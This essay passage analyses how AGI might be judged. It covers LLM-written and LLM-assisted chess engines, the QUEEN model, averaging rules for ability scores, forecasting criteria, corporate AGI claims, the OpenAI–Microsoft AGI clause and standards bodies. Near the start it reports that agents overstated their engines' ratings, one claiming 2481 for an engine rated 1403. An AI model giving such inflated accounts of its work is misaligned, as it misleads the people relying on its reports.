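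The agents were less reliable at measuring strength. Most of the ratings they gave their engines were too high, and one engine with a claimed rating of 2481 turned out to have a rating of 1403. They had usually played too few games, too fast. Two engines also relied on existing chess libraries. For one of them, Acher had asked for an engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, but the agent's early drafts used a Python library to apply the rules and CSS only to draw the board.

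The highest reported strength comes from an engine that Claude wrote in about a week under one person's direction. In *Sable 1.6*, Hogarth (2026) estimates the engine's rating at about 3200 on the CCRL scale, based on 640 games against engines with published ratings. The engine evaluates positions with a neural network that Hogarth trained on its games against itself. Hogarth writes that most of the technical choices came from Claude, and describes the human role as "more director, operator and tester than architect". Still, Hogarth decided which ideas to pursue and which results were real improvements.

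Chollet credited the intelligence behind Deep Blue to its engineers. By the same reasoning, a model that writes a chess engine deserves an engineer's credit, even though the engine plays the games. However, Deep Blue's engineers had to work out much that is now in textbooks and on websites. Acher and Jézéquel found no copied engines apart from the borrowed libraries, but 11 of the 26 engines they compared in detail shared a numerical setting found in a public guide to chess programming. Writing such an engine is good evidence of programming skill, but weaker evidence that the model could devise a method for a game nobody has studied.

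### Calling Stockfish

A model that calls Stockfish only passes messages to and from the engine, so the result reveals almost nothing about the model's own chess.

The engine does not need powerful hardware. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, adapted Stockfish to run on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor from 1995, and estimated its rating at 3300 ± 87. If a criterion allows any tool, an ordinary 1990s desktop computer running a modern engine can meet its chess requirement, even if that requirement is to play as well as the best humans.

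Using an engine would be more impressive if nobody had told the model that one was available. The model would have to recognise that it plays badly, look for a better method and check that the program worked. Those are useful general abilities, but it would need the same ones to convert a file or look up a train time.

### QUEEN, a language model with a chess network inside

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University described QUEEN, a model that has part of a chess engine built in rather than calling one as a tool. One of its two main parts is a neural network from the engine Leela Chess Zero that plays at a nearly superhuman level even without search. The other is SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model with little or no special training in chess.

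The Leela network reads the position and produces internal signals for each of the 64 squares. At 16 points in the language model, an added layer brings in these signals through a process called cross-attention. The layer scores each square for its relevance to the text that the model is producing, and converts the scores into weights:

weight of a square = e^(its score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all 64 squares)

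If the square e4 scores 6 and every other square scores 0, e4 gets a weight of 403/(403 + 63), or about 0.86. The layer combines the signals in these proportions and adds the result to the language model's own signals. A gate controls how much it adds. It starts at zero, so the chess network has no effect at first, and opens gradually during training.

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only the connecting layers and new symbols for the pieces and squares, using the questions about present and future positions described earlier. By the end of this stage, the model correctly answered about 96% of the hardest kind of question, which concerns the moves and attacks available in a future position. They then trained it on about 8,400 analyses written by GPT-5.6 Sol, after using Stockfish to remove those that recommended illegal or bad moves. This version had a rating of 1782.

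Seven rounds of search and retraining followed. Each round worked like this:

1. The model analyses a position and proposes three moves. If Stockfish judges all three to be bad, its own choice replaces the worst one.
2. The model analyses the positions that these moves lead to. If it makes a mistake in one of them, the procedure starts again from that position, up to a limit.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into an explanation of the original position. It must recommend the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
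4. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the model's original one at the first move where they differ. The researchers discard the explanation if the new move is worse.
5. The model trains on the remaining explanations, usually about 250,000 of them.

If the three moves in step 3 lead to positions worth −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns to the opponent, the first move is best and the original position is worth +2.25 to the player. This is Shannon's minimax rule applied one move deep. The next version of the model learns to reach the improved conclusion without analysing the three positions separately, and the next round builds on it. The ratings after each round were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697.

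The Leela network by itself is still stronger than QUEEN. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) notes that the paper rates Leela at 2987, 290 points higher. Adding a language model made the chess weaker but produced explanations, which Leela cannot give. The explanations are also flawed. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded how accurately each model used chess concepts, QUEEN scored 2.76 out of 5 and Sol gave itself 3.61.

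Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether QUEEN repeats Leela's choice and makes up a reason for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so it does not just copy Leela's first choice. But because the moves were almost equally good, the test does not show that QUEEN can judge a position independently when the choice matters.

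### What the rating of 514 means

Bhaskar and colleagues tested how much QUEEN depends on Leela by training a version without it. They gave this version a written list of the pieces and their squares instead, and trained it on the same questions about the board. They reported its rating as 514.

The rating of 514 is only a placeholder for losing all 32 games, since no rating can be calculated from a score of zero. The paper also gives 514 to an unrelated model that lost every game. The weakest of the eight opponents was rated 1978. A player rated 1000 should score about 0.03 points in 32 games against this group, and would almost certainly lose them all too.

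Novaknown subtracts 514 from 2697 and concludes that removing the engine lowers QUEEN's rating by 2,183 points. Apart from the problem with the 514, this compares versions from different stages of training. The researchers removed Leela from the early version, which was rated 1782 with it. They did not put the version without Leela through the seven rounds, so we don't know how strong it would have become.

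The results on 1,000 chess puzzles are more informative, because they do not depend on the strength of an opponent. The early version with Leela avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.7% for the version without Leela. A third version kept Leela but skipped the training on questions about the board. It also lost all 32 games, and its puzzle score was 1.3%. The early model therefore needed both the chess network and the training that taught the language model to interpret the network's signals.

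This comparison covers one small language model and one training method. It does not show that language models in general need a chess network, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 without one.

### The case for and against counting tools

People who want tools to count can point out that we judge people by what they can do with tools. We don't think less of an engineer for using a computer, and making tools is one of the clearest signs of human intelligence. A test that stops a language model from writing programs excludes one of its most useful general abilities. The line between a model and its tools is also hard to draw, because the model's private reasoning is text it writes for itself, and a file of notes is similar text stored elsewhere.

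On the other hand, a criterion that allows any tool may measure only the tool. If calling Stockfish counts, almost any program that can send a message plays superhuman chess, and the chess requirement excludes almost nothing. Human chess ratings also describe play without such help, because the Laws of Chess forbid players to use notes or advice, including an engine's, during a game.

A wide boundary can also give one system credit for another's work. AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof and that GPT-6 Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore not evidence that Astra could have produced it.

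One way to judge how much a tool contributes is to replace the language model with the simplest program that could do the same work. A short script can replace a model that calls Stockfish without weakening play. Leela can replace all of QUEEN and play better, although it can't explain its moves. No simple program could replace an agent that writes an engine from a general request.

Changing the rules, for example by letting knights make longer jumps as in the variant described earlier, would make these cases differ more. Nobody has run this comparison, so the prediction is based on the systems' designs.

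| Arrangement | What chooses the moves | Likely effect of the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, or with notes | The model | It has to apply the new rule in its own reasoning |
| Model that writes an engine | The model's program | The model can revise the program |
| Model that calls Stockfish | Stockfish | Stockfish gives answers for the old rules, and the model has to notice |
| QUEEN | The language model, using Leela's signals | The signals still reflect the old rules until someone retrains the network |

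The model that writes an engine may play ordinary chess the worst of these systems if the engine is poor, yet still adapt best. So it makes sense for a definition of AGI based on learning to count tools that the system makes or modifies during the test. A tool that already contains the required skill should count only if the criterion concerns what the system and its tools can do together.

### What a chess result should disclose

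A rating is much easier to interpret if the testers report the following:

- The exact model, its reasoning effort and the cost of the test.
- What the harness shows the model on each turn, what it keeps between turns, and how it handles illegal moves.
- Every tool the model could use, who made it, and whether the model used it.
- Any chess engine that is part of the model or that helped to train it. For QUEEN, this means both Leela and Stockfish.
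- Results for the model without the tool and for the tool without the model, under the same conditions.
- The opponents, the number of games and the margin of error, with a note if the player lost or won every game.
- What people contributed, including suggestions, corrections and decisions about which version to keep.

Testers who compare the result with human performance should also state what help the people had. ARC Prize, for example, tested Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

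## How test scores are combined into a verdict on generality

A chess result is only one of many scores. To reach a verdict on generality, testers need an aggregation rule, which turns those scores into a single score or a yes or no. The rule determines how much one failure matters. If a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 5% on chess, its average is 81.5% and its lowest score is 5%. Two testers who agree on every score could therefore disagree widely about how general the system is if one uses the average and the other uses the lowest score.

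### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, tests AI systems on ten broad abilities and takes an ordinary average, so each ability counts for 10% of the total. It takes the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which psychologists built from about a century of research into which test scores tend to rise and fall together. In the theory, each broad ability, such as reasoning, contains narrower ones, such as working out a rule from examples.

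| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Another version of the paper gives GPT-5 a total of 58%.

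None of the tests involves chess or any other board or video game, so a system that can't play chess loses no points directly. It might lose a few elsewhere because of the weakness that makes it bad at chess. Planning is worth one point, and so is a state-tracking test in which the system updates a short list, for example by appending 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reversing it. GPT-4 got full marks for this kind of task, but GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, kept losing track of the pieces in its game against the Atari. A list of three or four numbers is probably too short to reveal the problem, since a chess game starts with 32 pieces and the position changes on every move.

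A system needs a total of 100% to count as AGI, so it must get full marks on every ability. Although the scores are averaged, strength in one area cannot make up for a missing point in another. Aguilera Briones likewise reads the framework as requiring parity with a well-educated adult across the whole profile. Some well-educated adults would fail, because full marks for working out rules require a result in the top 10% of people on a well-known type of pattern puzzle. Someone of average ability would lose two points there alone.

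A total of 100% requires full marks on all ten scores, but strengths can offset weaknesses in the lower totals that people use to judge how close a system is to AGI. A system could reach 90% without being able to store any new memories. *A Definition of AGI* warns that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Reasoning tests are good at predicting how well people do on other mental tests, but this may not be true of AI systems, so the paper gives reasoning the same weight as the other abilities. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that even with equal weights, abilities whose scores vary more between systems have more effect on the total. Of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, reasoning accounts for seven, general knowledge for one and speed for none.

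In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI rates newer models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5 has 150 points on this index, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has about 162. But 100 points on the index does not mean AGI, so we can't convert the gain of about 12 points into a percentage of progress towards AGI. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored zero for storing memories, but the best systems may now score higher.

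### Averages that penalise weak scores

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets excellent scores hide a complete failure. In people, mental abilities depend on one another, and a poor working memory can hold back reasoning and learning. Fourati therefore wants a measure that rewards balance, and bases it on the generalised mean:

M_p = ((1/n) × Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

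Here n is the number of scores, s_i is the i-th score, and Σ means the sum over all n scores. The exponent p controls how much strong scores can make up for weak ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, weak scores count for more. The formula is undefined when p is 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score.

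The system with nine scores of 90 and one of 5 shows how much this matters. Its harmonic mean is

10 / (9 × 1/90 + 1/5) = 10 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 33.3

The single score of 5 contributes 0.2 to the bottom of the fraction, twice as much as the other nine scores together.

Fourati considers the lowest score too crude because it ignores progress in every ability except the weakest. Fourati instead proposes averaging M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

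| Rule | Nine scores of 90 and one of 5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 81.5 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 67.4 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 63 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% mainly because it scored zero for storing memories. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks. This number is arbitrary, but it has a large effect. Replacing the zero with 1% instead would give GPT-5 about 36%, and the tests are hardly precise enough to tell a system with 1% of human ability from one with none.

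Fourati also simulated a future model with GPT-5's scores but 30% for storing memories. By the formula, the new measure rises from 24% to about 55%, whereas the arithmetic mean rises only from 58% to 61%. A big jump is reasonable if poor memory really does limit the model's other abilities. But more than a third of the jump comes from having any measurable memory at all, because even a score of 1% would take the model to 36%.

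Fourati also compares these scores with results on other benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%, which is closer to 24% than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. Similarly, GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on a set of difficult reasoning questions. This is weak evidence because a model's benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the questions. GPT-5's score on an easier set of puzzles could have matched the arithmetic mean just as well.

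The argument from dependence also applies to some abilities much better than others. Someone who can't form new memories will struggle with almost everything, while someone who can't play chess will struggle only with chess. A rule that penalizes every weak score therefore makes sense for a short list of abilities that other tasks rely on, but much less sense for a list of ordinary tasks, because it would treat a person who has never learned chess as seriously impaired.

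### Turning a chess result into a percentage

Testers have to put chess scores on the same scale as other test scores before they can average them. Reynolds separates the question of whether a five-point gain means the same thing on every test from the question of whether a gain on one test may make up for a failure on another. Writing every score as a number from 0 to 100 does not settle either question.

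An Elo rating has no natural maximum, so the tester must choose what counts as full marks. One option is to use the player's expected score against a fixed opponent. A player rated 1500 would then get 50% against an opponent with the same rating, but only about 0.05% against Magnus Carlsen.

| Opponent that sets the chess score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Club player rated 1500 | 86 | 85 |
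| Magnus Carlsen | 81 | 43 |

The choice of opponent changes the arithmetic mean by five points and halves the geometric mean, although the system plays the same chess. Stricter rules are therefore much more sensitive to how the tester defines a low score.

Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing systems directly with people. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and record what percentage the system outperforms. Many of these adults can't play chess, so on a chess task a system might beat half the sample just by knowing the rules.

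Their proposal also has ten headings, which they call faculties, but the list differs from the one in *A Definition of AGI*. For example, it includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking). They present the ten results as a profile rather than adding them together, and write that a system which lags behind humans in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". This is close to judging a system by its lowest score. Within a faculty, however, they suggest that the simplest approach is to combine the task results into one score. If chess were one of twenty tasks under problem solving, a system could fail it and still do well in that faculty. But if it did badly at problem solving as a whole, high scores in other faculties would not make up for it.

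Requiring a system to match the typical person in each of the ten faculties is still demanding, since most people would fall below the median in at least one.

Whether other strengths can make up for bad chess also depends on what the verdict is for. Reynolds gives the example of a law firm that uses an AI system to write research memos and treats an untraceable citation as unacceptable, however good the rest of the memo is. Similarly, a company that wants an AI chess teacher should reject a system that makes illegal moves, but a law firm has no reason to care about them. A verdict on general intelligence has no single use, which is one reason people struggle to agree on which failures should be decisive.

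An average can also stay the same while the scores behind it change a lot. Reynolds looked at data from an experiment that compared models' benchmark scores with and without irrelevant information added to the questions. In the median of the 32 comparisons, the overall score changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average, some up and some down. A new version of a language model could likewise lose most of its chess ability, improve slightly at many other tasks and end up with the same total, so readers would need the separate chess score to see the loss.

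### How finely testers divide the tasks

Failing at chess lowers the overall score more when chess is a larger part of the test. The table shows the result for a system that gets zero at chess and full marks for everything else. The geometric mean is calculated with a millionth of full marks in place of the zero, as in Fourati's calculations.

| Chess is one of | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
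|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal scores | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 equal scores | 99 | 87 | 0 |
| 1,000 equal scores | 99.9 | 98.6 | 0 |

With ten scores, the failure lowers the arithmetic mean by 10 points and the geometric mean by 75. With a thousand, it lowers them by 0.1 and 1.4 points, so the choice between the two averages hardly matters. A longer list of scores makes any one failure matter less under either average.

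Using the lowest score has the opposite effect. Every task added to the list is another chance to fail, so every human would fail a long enough list. If the results are independent, someone with a 99% chance of passing each task would pass all of a thousand tasks only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Fourati gives an example of how much the level of detail matters. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning comes from five narrower abilities. It has full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, half marks for working out rules, and zero for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the system has to sort cards by a rule that it guesses from feedback and that changes without warning. With the original weights, the arithmetic mean of the five scores is 70% and the geometric mean is 19%. If all five count equally, the geometric mean falls to about 5%. Adaptation is worth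 only one point out of a hundred in the whole framework, yet in the equally weighted geometric mean it removes nearly all of GPT-5's credit for reasoning. Failing at chess could have the same effect if chess were a separate item under reasoning.

Testers can reduce the effect by sorting tasks into groups and averaging within each group before comparing the groups. Adding a hundred more chess puzzles would then measure chess ability more precisely without giving chess more weight. But someone still has to choose the groups, including whether chess belongs with planning, with reasoning or in its own group.

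### Lists of tasks to pass

A pass list marks each task as passed or failed and sets how many passes are enough, instead of averaging scores. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI similarly require success at most tasks, but they don't fix the number.

According to AGI Society, Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus returned to these criteria in September 2026, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived." Their rule is a precise form of the threshold version of the disqualification argument. If chess were on such a list, failing at it would use up one of the two allowed failures but would not disqualify a system by itself.

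If a system has a 90% chance of success at each of ten unrelated tasks, allowing up to two failures raises its chance of passing from 35% to 93%. The rule's drawback is that, like a plain average, it counts a failure at a basic task the same as a failure at an obscure one.

The forecasting website Metaculus has a list with no allowance for failure. In a question opened in January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters when a single system would meet four requirements:

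- Pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, at the level of the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- Do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs common sense to tell what a word such as "it" refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
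- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 of its rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question describes the four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. This is doubtful for the mathematics exam, because by definition only about a quarter of the students who take it reach the required score. The system must also be unified, a requirement that is meant to exclude a bundle of four narrow programs. For instance, it must be able to explain how it solved an exam question or report on its progress in the game.

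The question was still open in late October 2025, when the forecasters' combined estimate for the date was October 2027. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, wrote on social media that three of the four requirements had been met, with only the Atari game left. His post was not a ruling by Metaculus, and it credited the successes to three different models: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the exam. The question requires one system to meet all four requirements, so these results do not strictly satisfy even those three, although a newer model might well do so.

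The Metaculus list includes *Montezuma's Revenge* but not chess, and gives that game the role some critics want to give chess. A system that met every other requirement but failed at this 1980s video game would still not count as even weakly general. In one respect, the requirement is more reasonable than requiring skill at chess, because the system has to learn the game within a fixed amount of practice. A similar requirement for chess might give the system 100 hours to learn to finish a game without an illegal move. Most adults could do that, including those who have never played.

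## Who decides what counts as AGI, and why no standards body has

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, crediting Astra with achieving it after training on 100,000 of his company's chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

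Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test that Astra had passed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. Huang had already declared AGI once that year, on different grounds. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw the first time. Both declarations could be true, but it is hard to tell what would have counted as evidence against either.

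Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester criticised Marcus too, though it agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing. It noted that Marcus had helped develop the definition in *A Definition of AGI* but was now using ten tasks from a bet, some of which seemed to require superintelligence. Without a settled criterion, supporters can choose an easy standard and critics a hard one.

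A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed since the Turing test of 1950. It found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The proposed tests measure very different things. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built the machine, while other benchmarks on the society's list cover robots, scientific discovery and the crash rates of self-driving cars.

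The evidence about Astra was also incomplete. For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's published scores ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 41.4% on a benchmark called AutomationBench. Complete results would not settle whether Astra counts as AGI, because there is no agreement on which of these tests matter or what score is enough.

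ARC Prize sensibly refuses to treat a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. The test is easy for people and hard for machines, so failing it shows that a machine lacks an ability people have, but a machine that passes may still lack other human abilities.

### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a more practical reason to define AGI, because for several years money and legal rights depended on the definition. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to Aguilera Briones, who relies on public reporting, it was initially up to OpenAI to decide whether that had happened. OpenAI therefore had a financial interest in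 its own decision.

The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter is too vague for a contract. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial condition. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the condition as an addition to the charter's requirement rather than a replacement.

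If that is right, a narrow program that earned $100 billion by designing drugs would not have counted as AGI, because it could not do most kinds of work. But the condition could also have excluded a general system. If several companies had equally capable systems, competition might have pushed prices too low for any of them to earn $100 billion. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it also depends on rivals, customers and costs. The condition reportedly concerned the ability to generate profits, so someone would have had to forecast them unless the money had already come in.

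In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify what evidence they would need. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process remained the same. Two months later, new terms removed most of the consequences of a declaration (Microsoft, 2026).

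| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Cloud services that can offer OpenAI's models to other companies' software | Only Microsoft's, until AGI | Any |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of technical progress |
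| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

Under the October terms, OpenAI would have gained from a verified declaration and Microsoft would have lost, so it made sense to give the decision to an outside panel. The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, since the public documents do not show why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel still has a role. The rights to research methods might still depend on the panel.

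By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, OpenAI's payments no longer depended on whether it had reached AGI. A year earlier, formally declaring the same thing could have started a process worth billions of dollars.

### ISO, NIST and IEEE

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does define AGI, in ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terminology published with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard defines narrow AI as a system that focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem, and general AI, or AGI, as a system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance".

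The definition includes no test and does not list the tasks, say how many make a broad range, or specify who has to be satisfied. A note adds that people often use "AGI" in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform all the tasks a human can. The standard records both senses without choosing between them. A system that fails at chess can still be an AGI under the main definition, but not under the stronger sense if chess counts as one of the tasks.

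The 2022 text also classed the AI systems of its day as narrow and said nobody yet knew whether general ones were feasible. ChatGPT appeared a few months later. Two people could apply the ISO definition correctly and still disagree about whether ChatGPT handled a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, because they could have different standards for what is satisfactory.

ISO publishes measurement standards for AI when the task is clear. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers how to assess programs that sort items into categories, such as one that labels photographs of leaves as healthy or diseased. Each item has a correct label, so testers can count the errors, but there is no equivalent count for generality.

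The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that can produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This definition covers the chess engine Stockfish as well as GPT-6 Astra. The framework helps organisations manage the risks of whatever system they use. Neither it nor NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI sets a threshold for AGI. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but for specific dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

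The engineering association IEEE came closer to the subject in *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose 2017 draft had a chapter on how to develop AGI and superintelligence safely, though not on how to recognise them. One of IEEE's later, narrower standards, IEEE 7001, sets testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, based on what different groups, such as users and accident investigators, need to know. So a standards body can set levels for an abstract quality if it first decides who needs the information and why.

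### How the EU regulates generality without defining AGI

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The Act does not compare these models with people or specify a level at which they become AGI.

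The introductory text of the EU's AI Act says that a model with at least a billion parameters (the numerical settings that change during training), trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as significantly general. In 2025 the European Commission added a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This rule would exclude a chess network like AlphaZero's, however much computing it used, because it produces only moves and evaluations, but would include a language model trained above that threshold even if it couldn't finish a legal game.

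A stricter set of duties applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has capabilities of this kind if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. For most language models, a good estimate is

training calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. With half as much text it would need 6 × 10^24 and fall below it. The company can work this out before training begins, whereas it can't know what the model will be able to do.

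Computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers Musser interviewed about Astra, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn from much less reading. Such a system might be far below the EU threshold. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate other models as having systemic risk. The Commission can consider, among other things, how many tasks a model performs without extra training, how well it can learn new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. People argue about many of the same factors when they define AGI, but the Commission can weigh them without deciding whether a model is an AGI.

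### Would these obstacles stop a standards body?

The most obvious reason there is no standard is that people disagree about what to measure. In Musser's interviews, Blaise Agüera y Arcas says AGI arrived with language models. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. Bach objects to how much data and computing such models need to learn, and a higher score for Astra would not answer that objection.

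Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which people keep arguing about because the words for them express approval as well as describe. Calling something art often praises it, and so does calling a machine intelligent, so more evidence about the machine will not necessarily end the argument.

Standards often set thresholds by convention. FIDE awards the grandmaster title to players who reach a rating of 2500 and achieve grandmaster-level results over at least 27 games. Nobody thinks that chess understanding changes suddenly at 2500, but the convention works because players accept FIDE's authority and are all playing the same game. ISO has agreed on a definition of AGI, though a loose one, so disagreement explains the lack of a test better than the lack of a definition does.

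A second explanation is that models outgrow benchmarks too quickly. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and Astra had almost completed the new version by September. ARC Prize says its benchmarks must advance as AI does. ISO typically takes about three years to develop a standard, so a test that was hard when the committee first met might be easy by the time ISO published it.

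This is a good reason not to put a fixed list of questions in a standard, but the standard could instead specify how to write new ones. Driving examiners use different roads and traffic every day without redefining what a competent driver is. The harder problem is keeping the difficulty constant. If one year's questions are harder than the previous year's, a system that fails might have passed the year before.

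Money also makes agreement harder. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports Huang's declaration alongside a promise of 400,000 more of the chips NVIDIA sells. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement, and cite the reported $100 billion condition as one example.

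Their explanation fits the contract well but does not fit every definition. Legg and Hutter's formula has no obvious commercial use, since nobody can calculate it. Companies' interests also conflict. Under the October 2025 terms, an early declaration would have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. Aguilera Briones adds that a single company may want to sound close to AGI when it raises capital and far from it when it faces regulation. These conflicts would slow a standards committee down but would not make its work impossible, because such committees are used to members with something to sell and have rules to stop any one of them from deciding the outcome.

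The fourth explanation is that people who make decisions about AI usually need categories other than AGI. Axios reports, for example, that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited access to the most powerful cyber capabilities. It did so because of this one dangerous ability, and would have had the same reason whether or not Astra counted as AGI.

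Legislators have made similar choices. The EU uses computing power and a loose idea of generality, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26 calculations. So far, few governments or industries have needed a common rule for AGI. This probably explains the inaction of standards bodies better than disagreement, changing technology or commercial pressure, since committees can deal with those problems when a common rule is needed.

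### Is generality impossible to certify?

Majumdar offered a more fundamental explanation in January 2026, arguing that no absolute standard of AGI is possible. His definition has the form

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

which means that agent A is an AGI relative to four things: a family of tasks T, the probability μ of each task coming up, a way of scoring performance Π, and a budget B of time, computing, memory, practice and tool use. The agent has to meet nine requirements, including breadth, learning within a task, transfer from earlier tasks and knowing how likely it is to succeed.

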